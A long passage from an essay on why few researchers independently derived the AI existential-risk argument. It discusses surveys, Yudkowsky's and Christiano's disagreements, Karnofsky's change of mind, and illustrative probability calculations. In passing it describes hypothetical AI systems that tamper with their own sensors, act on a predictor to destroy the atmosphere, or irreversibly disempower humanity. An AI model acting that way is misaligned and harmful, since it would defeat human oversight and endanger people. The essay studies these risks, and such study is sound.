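Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline saying that experts don't think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that the survey had not asked about a threat to humanity. Etzioni had called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that anybody who chose a later date saw no danger. Russell, who had been convinced of the danger for three years, had himself chosen a later date. He and Dafoe wrote that the same figures would have supported a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable.

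Bostrom had used a survey that did ask about harm. It went to the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad on balance or extremely bad. Etzioni responded graciously. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he maintained that scientists should assess claims about AI risk using data. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute that Bostrom ran at Oxford, reported that a closer comparison found the two surveys' results similar. (Dafoe was an associate there, so this was not a neutral referee.)

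Dafoe and Russell were right that a danger more than 25 years away can still be serious, as with climate change. But Etzioni's numbers remain decent evidence that people thought less about the subject because they expected superintelligence to be far off. Of the 80 Fellows, 74 put it more than 25 years away or ruled it out. The 20 who answered "never" rejected the first step of the argument, and the other 54 accepted that step but had little reason to spend their working hours on the remaining four steps.

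Hinton and Bengio became more interested in 2023 as their forecasts shortened, which is what we would expect if distance was the main obstacle. But people can still think about a risk they believe is remote. Dafoe and Russell name Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky as people who pointed to the risk, and know of no claim by any of them that superintelligence was imminent. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), cites Good's 1965 forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, which was 35 years ahead and well past Etzioni's horizon.

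Dafoe and Russell also give a historical reason to distrust experts who think a technology is remote. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. But they picked this example because the expert was wrong, so it is weak evidence of how often experts are wrong.

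### Nobody's subject

Chalmers thought the intelligence explosion should have fascinated philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers, but he observed that it hadn't. Most discussion had taken place in internet forums, popular books and workshops that MIRI organised. He guessed that the idea's "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off.

His paper also suggests why the subject did not clearly belong to any one field. Whether an intelligence explosion will happen depends on what intelligence is and whether machines can have it. Whether it would be good depends on how intelligence relates to values. Engineers can easily regard the question about values as one for philosophers, who can in turn regard the other question as engineering.

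Chalmers, a first-rate philosopher, became interested in these ideas as a student, before he first heard explicitly of the "singularity" in 1997. More than a decade passed before an invitation to speak at MIRI's Singularity Summit in 2009 spurred him to think further and write the paper. Some scientists may likewise have had part of the idea but never had a reason to finish working it out.

Things were not much better inside computer science. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. (This is the same David Krueger who shocked his labmates in Montreal.) They suggest four historical reasons:

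- Keeping humanity safe involves so many present and future people that no single researcher can easily take it on as a goal.
- Computer scientists had no culture of writing about the harm their inventions might do.
- Most of the relevant work also applies to smaller safety problems, so researchers tend to explain it in terms of those.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, which deters some academics.

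On the second point, they quote a 2018 proposal by Hecht and colleagues, who wrote that computer scientists were behaving like a medical profession that published the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. The third point means the historical record may undercount discoverers. A researcher who worried about machines pursuing the wrong goal might have published the idea in a paper about cleaning robots, and nobody would now recognise it as part of the risk argument.

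If able scientists didn't derive the argument unaided because no field was responsible for it, we would expect its pieces to be scattered across several fields and put together by people outside the usual departments. That is roughly what happened. Wilczek took the second step from Hume, and Hopfield supported the fourth from physics. Bostrom, who had his own institute, and Yudkowsky, who had no academic post, assembled the whole argument.

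This explanation works better for physicists and economists than for AI researchers. AI had been a field since 1956, and many of its founders wanted to build machines as intelligent as people. Few questions are more natural for AI researchers to ask than what happens if they succeed, yet Russell didn't ask it until a comic novel prompted him to.

### An argument without data

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of objections to AI risk, quotes Michael Shermer, who founded the Skeptics Society. He objected that doomsday scenarios involve "a long sequence of if-then contingencies" and fail if any one of them fails. The objection is reasonable. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole argument has only about a 35 per cent chance of holding, and most scientists have learned from experience to give untested steps odds lower than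 90 per cent.

The risk argument has only five steps, though, and a 35 per cent chance of extinction would still be appalling. Some steps could also fail without making us safe, since Wiener's machine was dangerous merely because it was fast and took instructions literally. Shermer's point is therefore a reason to doubt the strong conclusion, but a poor reason to ignore the subject. But this section asks what scientists actually do, and those who distrust long chains of untested reasoning are unlikely to build one on their own.

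In most technical fields, people settle disagreements slowly, by trying things and seeing clearly what fails. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who puts the odds of catastrophe well below Yudkowsky's, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. Nobody will therefore be forced to solve it until too late, and people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions. If he is right, scientists could miss the argument by waiting for experiments to settle the matter, a habit that works well in almost every other field.

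On this account, people trained in proof should have seen the danger sooner than people trained in experiment. Turing, Wiener and Vinge were mathematicians and Good was a statistician, which fits, but many early computer scientists came from mathematics anyway. Philosophers are used to abstract arguments too, and they weren't especially receptive. A writer at the philosophy blog Rationally Speaking (2009) described hearing Chalmers argue that there would soon be AI, then "AI+", then "AI++". The writer thought that few people in the room were impressed and complained that Chalmers refused to define any of the three. That complaint was about clarity as much as data, and Chalmers did define the terms in the published paper, where AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

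### Unwelcome and welcome conclusions

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who is convinced of the danger, attributes much of the scepticism to self-interest. Researchers whose salaries, grants and stock options depend on AI have a motive not to see that it may be unsafe. He likens the industry to tobacco and oil companies, and reports that senior researchers who were worried about funding contacted people who had written about deliberately malicious AI. Sceptics have also called the concern "comical", "paranoid" and "technopanic", which is unlikely to encourage others to take it up. Yampolskiy also gives a motive other than money, quoting the risk researcher Seth Baum's suggestion that superintelligence threatens people's sense of their own worth. Bengio gave a similar account of his own resistance.

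If researchers kept quiet to protect their reputations, they should express more worry in surveys than in their papers, and there is some sign that they do. Critch and Krueger cite a 2016 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Yet four years later Critch and Krueger could not find one technical agenda that treated the subject at length.

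That gap may have other causes, because ticking a box takes a few seconds and doesn't commit the respondent to anything. The questionnaire also gave human extinction as an example, so the answers don't show that any respondents had thought of it on their own.

A more basic weakness of the self-interest explanation is that chemists and economists, who had no financial stake in AI, didn't derive the argument either, as far as we know. Self-interest could also bias people who work on AI safety, since they would lose their jobs if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Yampolskiy compares sceptics to climate change deniers because, he says, both reject a scientific consensus. But the consensus he means is largely that of AI safety researchers, many of whom joined the field because they already believed in the risk, whereas climate scientists didn't have to believe in global warming to enter theirs.

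Other researchers expected machines to take over from humans and welcomed the prospect. Moravec looked forward to his "mind children", Minsky said that robots would inherit the Earth as our children, and Sutton thinks people should plan for succession. Yampolskiy includes "Let the Smarter Beings Win" in his list of ethical objections. This attitude explains why several books and talks predict the end of human control so calmly, but only the few people who had already foreseen that outcome could hold it.

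Most of the optimists had probably missed a step, rather than accepted the whole argument and disagreed only about whether the outcome was bad. Moravec wanted robots to carry on a culture that would otherwise die with the Earth, which assumes that they would want to. If high intelligence can go with any goal, the robots might make paperclips instead and have no culture at all. Yudkowsky made much the same omission in 2000, when he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Someone could accept the second step and still be content with any successor, but that would be an odd preference.

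### A rare way of thinking

Yudkowsky's own explanation is the most critical of everyone else. *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, June 2022) lists 43 points about why he expected powerful AI to kill everyone. Most are about the technical difficulty of alignment, but the last few concern the people who work on it. He writes that he figured out the difficulties "using the null string as input", a programmer's way of saying he started from nothing. He has little hope of real alignment work from people who waited for someone else to persuade them that there was a problem.

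He admits he doesn't know what the ability to notice such difficulties consists of or how to train others in it. He suspects it is related to "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system will fail instead of how it will work. He also mentions a refusal to follow scripts and an ability to work in a chaotic field. Elsewhere in the list he blames scientific education. In his view, most scientists have never had to work on a puzzle with no established framework and no authority to say which parts matter, and they don't realise how much harder that is.

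He therefore thinks that hiring celebrated geniuses from other fields for $5 million apiece would not help much. They proved themselves in fields where results quickly show who is right, and might do worse without that feedback. They also chose fields where their brilliance would be easy to see, which may not have been where humanity most needed them. Since the ability is rare, most of them presumably lack it. Their funders couldn't tell good work from bad either. He concedes that very talented people who are interested and have done the reading, especially those still in their twenties, have a better chance than a random person. He would have a little more hope if funders credibly promised big money for good work once it exists, and kept that promise separate from advance payments to people who might produce some.

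He argues that reading the list and agreeing with it cannot make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it unprompted. As far as he could see, nobody had done so in the roughly five years he had been busy with other things. He allows that somebody might have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up, though he is not optimistic about this. He had tried hard to replace himself before his health got worse. Twenty-one years after he started, he was still the one writing the list, and he took that as a sign that humanity was on course to die. In a world likely to survive, he writes, half the people going into string theory would have gone into alignment, and normal geniuses would be pointing out lethal problems.

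Yudkowsky's remark about feedback is reasonable, and Christiano similarly says that alignment was chosen for its importance, while most research problems are chosen because somebody can solve them. No laureate is known to have worked out the argument alone, which also fits. Yudkowsky's claim to have started from nothing is harder to accept. *AGI Ruin* assumes orthogonality and instrumental convergence and refers readers who don't know them to other introductions, so the claim covers the difficulties within the fourth step, not the whole risk argument. He may well have found those difficulties by himself, but he had already met the idea of a singularity in Vinge's writing, and he began by denying the second step.

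Christiano disputes the rest. He thinks the list is mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritize, and that its selection of points reflects what Yudkowsky happens to find important. As a counterexample, he cites a report that the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, had published on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a machine to tell us what it knows. By his count, the report contains at least ten difficulties that are as severe as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list. About half of them overlap with that list, and he thinks the others are, if anything, more important. One is that a machine judged by its sensors can tamper with them. Another is that a machine trained to predict human judgements will learn to copy human errors.

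This is good evidence that other people can find new difficulties. But Christiano had been arguing with Yudkowsky about AI for years, so it isn't evidence that they could have started from nothing.

A commenter under Christiano's reply went further and called it insane to think that only people who discovered the problem themselves can make progress on it. The commenter could think of no other field like that, and pointed out that nobody demands this of people who work on climate change. Similarly, few physicists could have come up with quantum mechanics, but thousands have done valuable work with it since.

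Yudkowsky's best answer would be that climate scientists and physicists find out when they are wrong. In a field without such correction, someone who can't spot a fatal flaw alone may spend a whole career on a dead end. That is a good reason to want people who can find the next flaw. But finding a twenty-first flaw after reading about twenty is not obviously the same skill as finding all of them unaided. Yudkowsky asserts that it is, and everything he says about converts depends on that assertion.

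The same commenter had privately written a list of disagreements with *AGI Ruin* that matched much of Christiano's. Yudkowsky asked, "Why privately?!" The commenter explained, among other things, that writing it up would have taken a lot of effort and that a newcomer's opinions might look like ramblings. So an able person had worked out a fair part of a well-known reply and would have left no public record of it if Christiano had not published first. Others might have written much of Yudkowsky's list without publishing it.

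The explanation would also be circular if the only evidence that scientists lack the ability is that they failed to see the problem. If the missing ability is security mindset, there is a separate test, because cryptographers and security engineers should have been among the first to worry. Turing and Good were both codebreakers, but they worked together and discussed machine intelligence, so they hardly count as two cases.

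### A mistaken argument

Perhaps good thinkers don't arrive at the argument because it is wrong. Etzioni said in late 2014 that the popular dystopian vision of AI is wrong for one simple reason: "it equates intelligence ..." (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, 2015). LeCun's objection about evolution and the drive to dominate is similar.

Together, these objections are a reasonable explanation. Engineers who have spent their careers on programs that do nothing until somebody runs them have no reason to think of the third step, because everything they have built is a counterexample. Their failure to derive the argument would then come from their knowledge of machines, not from timidity or lack of imagination.

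Etzioni described the programs of the day fairly, and he is still right that autonomy doesn't follow from intelligence. But customers want machines that can finish a long task without supervision, and companies now build and sell such agents. Like Russell's coffee-fetcher, these agents have a task and some means to carry it out. Etzioni's objection shows that danger isn't automatic, but it is less reassuring now that people are adding the autonomy deliberately.

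Some experts examined the argument and rejected it. In 2009 an AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion. Yampolskiy reports that the panel was sceptical both of the explosion and of any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Its members had just read the argument, so we can't infer from their response whether they would have derived it themselves. But distance and embarrassment are not the only reasons experts doubt it.

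Christiano makes the most detailed case, and he argues against the strong conclusion. He agrees that people must get alignment right the first time they run a system able to overpower them. But he says Yudkowsky often slides from this to the different claim that people can learn nothing useful from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano thinks people can build small models of the failures and study those. He also sees no reason to expect a single drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones, because developers keep training their systems as ability gradually rises. He argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research a great deal.

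He also thinks that natural selection, one of Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons, is a weak analogy. Animal breeding is closer, because developers can deliberately shape what they train, whereas nobody was steering evolution towards particular human desires. Christiano expects that people bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour, though the process might still fail far beyond that range. He considers MIRI's failure to find a solution weak evidence, because society has put very little effort into the problem and he doubts that MIRI could solve most of the problems that established fields solve routinely.

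He concludes that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations but makes claims much more confidently than the arguments allow, when we mostly don't know how hard alignment is. Events since 2022 have favoured his picture of how AI would develop over Yudkowsky's. Companies have released steadily stronger models, trained them on large numbers of smaller tasks, and used them in research while the models were still far from able to take over. That doesn't settle what happens with systems that could take over, where Yudkowsky expects the worst problems.

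If Christiano is right, able scientists don't derive near-certain doom because it doesn't follow from what anyone knows. This would explain why Hinton and Bengio accept the risk argument but stop well short of near-certainty. But it can't explain why so few people derived the risk argument, because Christiano also accepts that argument and thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and irreversibly disempower humanity.

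To explain that, a critic has to say which of the five steps is false, as Etzioni and LeCun do. The early record gives them a little support, since nobody before 2000 seems to have stated the second or third step as a general claim. Careful people may have stopped there because those steps were unsound. But most of the early writers stopped without giving a reason, and people who consider a step and reject it usually say why, as Samuel did in his answer to Wiener.

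### Which explanations can be true together

Distance, the lack of a home discipline, the lack of data and the risk to careers each make the others worse. Nobody sets up a department to study something a century away, and without a department there are few experiments and fewer jobs. Some invented numbers illustrate how few people might get past these ordinary obstacles. Suppose that 10,000 people work in AI and that one in ten expects superintelligence soon enough to care about it. One in ten of those spends serious time on what would happen next, one in five of those will trust an argument without data, and one in five of those is willing to publish. That leaves four people. The true number would probably be higher because the obstacles overlap. For example, somebody who expects superintelligence soon is more likely to think about the consequences. Still, these obstacles could explain why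 only a handful of people discovered the argument, even if it is sound and finding it takes no rare kind of mind.

Yudkowsky's explanation is compatible with all of this, since getting past the obstacles might take an unusual mind. The two explanations still compete, because the more the ordinary obstacles explain, the less is left for a rare ability to explain. The optimists also fit easily, as a small group who got past the first obstacle and then stopped for a reason of their own.

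The need for rare insight and a mistake in the argument cannot both explain why people missed the same claim, since nobody can have an insight into something false. But they can explain why people missed different claims. Someone might think, for example, that seeing the danger early took unusual clarity and that Yudkowsky then badly overestimated it.

Even if distance, academic boundaries and embarrassment explain nearly all of the silence, we still wouldn't know whether the argument is sound, because people can neglect a bad argument for bad reasons. An astronomer who ignores astrology only to protect a career, for example, is still right to ignore it.

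## Does the small number of independent derivations count against the argument?

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky raised this objection with the staff of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He had co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and he wanted to know what to tell the institute's existing donors. He said he agreed with many of its most controversial views, including that an AI with the wrong goals is an existential risk, but he doubted that its work would help. He knew too little about AI to trust his own intuitions, so he looked at what people who should know more were doing. The famous ones mostly ignored the institute's arguments, and the well-placed ones he knew personally shared his doubts.

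The staff answered by naming Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Thiel had given $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 that the institute had raised in the past year. According to the staff, Tallinn had spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good intellectual rebuttal, had found none, and had become a donor.

Karnofsky hadn't known about Tallinn and said that a conversation with him might help. He also said he had seen few knockdown answers to the institute's arguments, but that this could be because the people best placed to give them were more or less ignoring the institute. That remark also weakens his own objection. If the experts hadn't looked at the argument, he could infer little from their silence about whether it was sound.

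### What a failed search for rebuttals shows

Tallinn learned the argument from the institute rather than finding it on his own. In a phone call on 10 May 2011, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published with the emails that followed, he said that the institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He considered this by far its most important contribution. He added in June that the AI developers he talked to were usually unaware of the issue, and that those who did know about it had often learned of it, directly or indirectly, from the institute. His account suggests that much of the other support at the time also came from the institute's arguments.

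He did test the argument before he accepted it, though. How much his search shows depends on how likely he was to find a strong rebuttal if one existed. Suppose, to invent a number, that he had a 30 per cent chance of finding it in a few days. He would then find nothing 70 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent if there were no such rebuttal, so the failed search multiplies the odds that there is none by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. If most of the people he asked were hearing the argument for the first time, a 10 per cent chance is more realistic, and the multiplier falls to about 1.1. His remarks about developers suggest the lower figure.

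The emails also show that the search had missed a scenario. Karnofsky described a program that suddenly becomes far better than people at predicting the consequences of actions, without rewriting itself, and only reports its predictions. He compared it to Google Maps, which suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. Tallinn thanked him for "a scenario that i hadn't even considered". By the next day, Tallinn had answered that somebody could easily add a second program that acts on the predictions, for example by repeatedly asking what data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere.

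That is a decent answer, and Karnofsky agreed that such a predictor would be enormously dangerous, though he worried more about greedy or malicious users than about accidents. So his scenario was not a decisive rebuttal. But it is a fairly natural one to ask about, and it had apparently not come up in several days of asking around.

Dario Amodei, who now heads Anthropic, joined the call and raised a different doubt. Tallinn had compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they might not apply to what eventually happened. He said there might be no bomb, or the actions people associated with defusing it might be the ones most likely to set it off. An objection like this would be easy to miss in a search for rebuttals, because Amodei didn't identify which step of the argument was wrong.

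After six weeks, neither Karnofsky nor Tallinn had persuaded the other. In comments that *LessWrong* reprinted as *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky concluded that they disagreed about philosophy, such as how to act on low probabilities, and about how people would use AI, but apparently not about computer science. If he was right, the silence of famous computer scientists mattered less than he had supposed, because the open questions were mostly outside their field.

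Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky. SpaceDaily reports that in a September 2025 lecture he said the Antichrist of this century is a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* points out that Thiel once funded Yudkowsky. Thiel's donations were not much evidence for the five steps, and his later hostility doesn't count against any of them.

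### How many discoverers should we expect?

Three discoverers are few only if we had reason to expect more. A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that expectation.

Suppose that exactly three people derived the argument independently. Suppose also that a sound argument would have had six discoverers on average, and an unsound one would have had two, since some people would make the same mistake separately. If the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, as in the earlier test of Merton's multiple discoveries, the probability of exactly three is *m*³ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ 6, where *m* is the average and e is about 2.718.

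- If the argument is sound: 6³ × e⁻⁶ ÷ 6 = 216 × 0.00248 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.089
- If it is unsound: 2³ × e⁻² ÷ 6 = 8 × 0.135 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.180

Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.49, so the odds that the argument is sound roughly halve. A starting probability of 50 per cent would fall to about 33 per cent.

Suppose the obstacles described in the previous section kept half of the discoverers away, so that even a sound argument would attract only three on average. The probability of exactly three discoverers if the argument is sound becomes 3³ × e⁻³ ÷ 6 = 27 × 0.0498 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.224. The ratio is then 0.224 ÷ 0.180, or about 1.24, so the three discoverers count slightly in the argument's favour, and the person who started at 50 per cent should rise to about 55. If an unsound argument would still attract two on average, three discoverers stop counting in the argument's favour once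 a sound one would attract more than about 4.3 on average.

The obstacles would presumably also stop some people from reinventing a mistaken argument. If they also halve the number of people who would reinvent one, from two to one, the ratio rises to 3.65. A critic could reply that three is a generous count, because on a strict reading no known writer before 2000 derived most of the steps independently. The table gives the ratio for counts of three and zero.

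| Expected if sound | Expected if unsound | Ratio with three discoverers | Ratio with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.24 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.65 | 0.14 |

Finding no independent discoverers counts against the argument in every row, and always will as long as a sound argument would attract more of them than an unsound one. This is the critic's strongest case. But the more strictly we define discovery, the fewer discoverers we should expect, even for a sound argument. If we would expect only 0.5 strict discoverers of a sound argument and 0.1 of an unsound one, finding none multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.67, which is a mild reduction.

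The Poisson assumption also makes the count look more informative than it is. Li, Lin and Wu found that real discoveries cluster more than the assumption predicts. This clustering usually moves the ratio closer to 1.

These numbers are all guesses, and people can get whichever answer they prefer by choosing different guesses within a reasonable range. The calculation is still useful because it makes people state how many discoverers they expected, which they usually leave out. Anyone who says there are too few should give that number and explain it.

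### False ideas, published ideas and silence

Independent discovery is weaker evidence when an idea appeals to an intuition that most people share. For centuries inventors have designed wheels that were supposed to turn forever because the weights on one side hang further out. Many of them had probably never seen an earlier design, but they all trusted the same faulty intuition, so the large number of inventors is no reason to believe in perpetual motion.

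The fear that our creations will replace us is also a common intuition, so we should expect quite a few people to reach the risk argument's first step and its conclusion whether or not the argument is sound. If we would expect three such people in either case, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the count isn't evidence either way. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence are less intuitive, so separate discoveries of those two claims would be better evidence, but the early record has hardly any.

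Publication also limits the number of independent derivations, because people who have already heard an argument can't derive it independently. Natural selection could gain few independent discoverers after Darwin and Wallace published it in 1858, because biologists soon heard about it, and nobody thinks two is a suspiciously low number. Good's paper on ultraintelligent machines has been in print since 1965, and by 2011 Tallinn was already tracing developers' awareness to MIRI. A scientist who would have worked out the argument alone in 2016 may have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 instead. We would have to count that person as having learned the argument from others, or at best as unknown. So part of the shortage of independent derivations comes from the argument's publicity, and that part would exist even if the argument were sound and easy to find.

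Among the people who did not derive the argument, those who examined and rejected it are much stronger evidence against it than those who never considered it. If 950 of a thousand scientists had never thought about the question, and 30 of the 50 who examined the argument rejected it, the informative figure would be 30 out of 50, not the 980 out of a thousand who don't accept it. The panel of AI experts that reviewed the intelligence explosion in 2009 and came away sceptical belongs among the 30. Most of the famous people Karnofsky mentioned in 2011 may have belonged among the 950.

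He couldn't be sure of that, because an expert might hear a two-minute summary, think of a good objection and go back to work without telling anybody. To an outsider, that expert looks the same as one who never thought about the argument. Karnofsky suspected for years that this was happening.

### When to trust the experts

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally likely to be right about it. According to the equal weight view, peers who disagree should settle midway between their opinions. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Adam, who is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who is 40 per cent sure. An outsider who knew nothing else would settle on 60 per cent, and the essay argues that Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since neither has any reason to think the other is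 the one who is mistaken. In 1976, the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a related result, that two ideally rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their opinions are common knowledge between them.

The essay goes further than most philosophers, holding that your own conviction should count for no more than any other peer's and for much less than a specialist's. People who think the experts are wrong should ask themselves, "How are you better?" For instance, even if ideology distorts economics, amateur economists have ideologies too, and they know less economics.

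In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky attacks what he calls modest epistemology, the habit of thinking that you can't expect to do something unusual because you could be deluding yourself. One of the examples in his first chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, is alignment, which had almost no academic work before 2015. He asks whether he should have inferred that there was no productive work to do, since academics would otherwise have been doing it.

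Yudkowsky's answer depends on who gains from noticing an opportunity. A $20 bill on a quiet street is probably real and worth picking up, but one that has been lying for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people had a reason to take it. An apparent error in a stock price is like the bill in the station, since anyone who spotted a real error could make a fortune by correcting it. In contrast, Yudkowsky believed that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and that this mistake could persist for years even with plenty of economists pointing it out, because the bank's governors earned no bonus for getting policy right and nobody else could take over the job.

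On this view, the lack of discoverers isn't alarming, because for most of the period scientists had no money or prestige to gain from finding dangers in AI, and an important idea could have gone unnoticed for decades. It would be alarming if they had been competing to find such dangers for a large prize. *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot*, a response to the book, agrees that people should judge case by case why experts might have missed something, and adds that this seems fairly obvious.

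Putting it into practice is harder, because a person can list several convincing reasons why scientists overlooked AI risk and still miss the real one. One reader of the chapter planned to buy new iPhones on release day and resell them in Argentina, and had plausible but probably wrong reasons why nobody else was doing it: few people speak Spanish well enough, and few want to queue at three in the morning. Another reader, who was from Argentina, replied that the more likely reason was import duties, sales tax and customs fees.

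Yudkowsky's own record is mixed too. He admits in the chapter that he endorsed a mistaken theory of obesity and lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster than he expected. In the comments on *In defence of epistemic modesty*, its author calls the record of Yudkowsky and the wider rationalist community against experts "highly adverse". This is a reason to doubt Yudkowsky's confidence when he disagrees with experts who have studied a question, but it matters less when they haven't studied it.

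The two sides are closer on AI risk than they sound. *Against Modesty's Bailey* accepts the weak claim that other people's opinions are evidence, but rejects the strong claim that you may not disagree much with expert consensus unless you have specific information the experts lack. The calculation above depends only on the weak claim. The modesty essay allows that an important subject sometimes has surprisingly few experts, and that it can be unclear whom to ask. For example, in the early 1940s explosives experts would probably have ruled out a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one, while the physicists on the Manhattan Project were building it.

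Adam and Beatrice can average their opinions about the tree only if both have looked at it. Academics had largely not examined AI risk in 2011, so I think Yudkowsky was right not to treat their inactivity before 2015 as a rejection of the argument. His case is weaker now, because many able researchers have since examined the argument and a good number of them reject at least its strong conclusion.

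### Karnofsky changes his mind

The modesty essay suggests that people who think they have seen something the experts missed can test this by making their argument public and seeing whether the experts are persuaded. Karnofsky watched something close to that test between 2013 and 2015, and it changed his mind. Karnofsky (2016) summarises what happened in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* and gives a full account in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, from Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell.

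He first heard about AI risk in 2007 and accepted at once that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and that nothing guaranteed it would have good aims. He held back because so few people with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI's views, which he regarded as the most important fact about the institute. He assumed that any topic this important would have a community of qualified experts. If those experts said nothing, they most likely had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage. By 2012, when he published a long critique of the institute, his best guess was that they had in mind the distinction he had put to Tallinn, between a program that reports and one that acts. His friends in technical fields often found that distinction intuitive.

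In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. They told him their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject or afraid of looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss it. He began a brief investigation in January 2014, and by June he guessed that people were neglecting the problem despite a reasonable chance that they could do something useful about it.

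Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that year. Karnofsky had skimmed it in advance and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a good deal of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him, and none of the researchers used his distinction between reporting and acting. Friends in the field also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. Experts who had never heard these points could not have been withholding objections to them.

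Reports from the Future of Life Institute's AI safety conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been wrong, and that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the subject. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. He didn't take the open letter that followed the conference as an endorsement of Bostrom, because its wording was broad.

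His reversal is fairly good evidence that experts were not withholding a decisive objection. He had a definite theory, it led him to expect a hostile reception for the book, and he reported that he was wrong. The reversal is weaker evidence that the argument is sound, because he judged the published criticisms himself, after years of saying that he wasn't qualified to. Someone who finds LeCun's objections convincing would have read the same reception differently. He was also now sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, though he considered his social circle a relatively minor influence.

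He also had technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, made it seem that a program that acts might be easier to build than one that only reports. He had considered that possibility in 2011 and thought it unlikely.

Karnofsky at first expected a sound argument to attract many expert supporters, but later expected far fewer because the experts he had been counting on did not exist. He decided to give less weight to missing endorsements and to investigate strange ideas sooner. He still thought it unwise to bet on an idea merely because it seemed logical and had no obvious flaw. He also wrote that he wouldn't necessarily call readers unreasonable for holding his earlier view and seeing no reason to change it.

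## Why did MIRI's own version spread slowly?

The reception of Bostrom's book swayed Karnofsky more than years of conversation with MIRI's staff had, although the message was much the same. So perhaps something about MIRI was holding back an argument that others could get across. MIRI wanted people to accept both the risk argument and its own remedy, which for years was a small expert team that would work out how to build a safe superintelligence. Later, it also wanted them to accept the strong conclusion. The risk argument won acceptance well ahead of the other two.

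### Was it slow?

At first the institute was hardly trying to persuade the public. Its official mission from 2000 to 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and its early publications were design documents such as "Coding a Transhuman AI". From about 2006 it turned to building communities. Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, hundreds of blog essays on clear thinking and AI, and then a free online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

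Some readers took the subject seriously early on. Karnofsky, writing for GiveWell (2010), said there were "enormous risks and upsides" in AI and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion. But he didn't think the institute was a good place to give money.

In October 2014 Scott Alexander argued in Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* that the idea of an intelligence explosion had gone in about a decade from crackpottery to something public intellectuals took seriously. Hawking, Musk, Tegmark and Russell had all paid attention to it, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was a *New York Times* bestseller with good reviews in the *Guardian*, the *Financial Times* and the *Economist*. Alexander had done odd jobs for MIRI, but these facts are easy to check.

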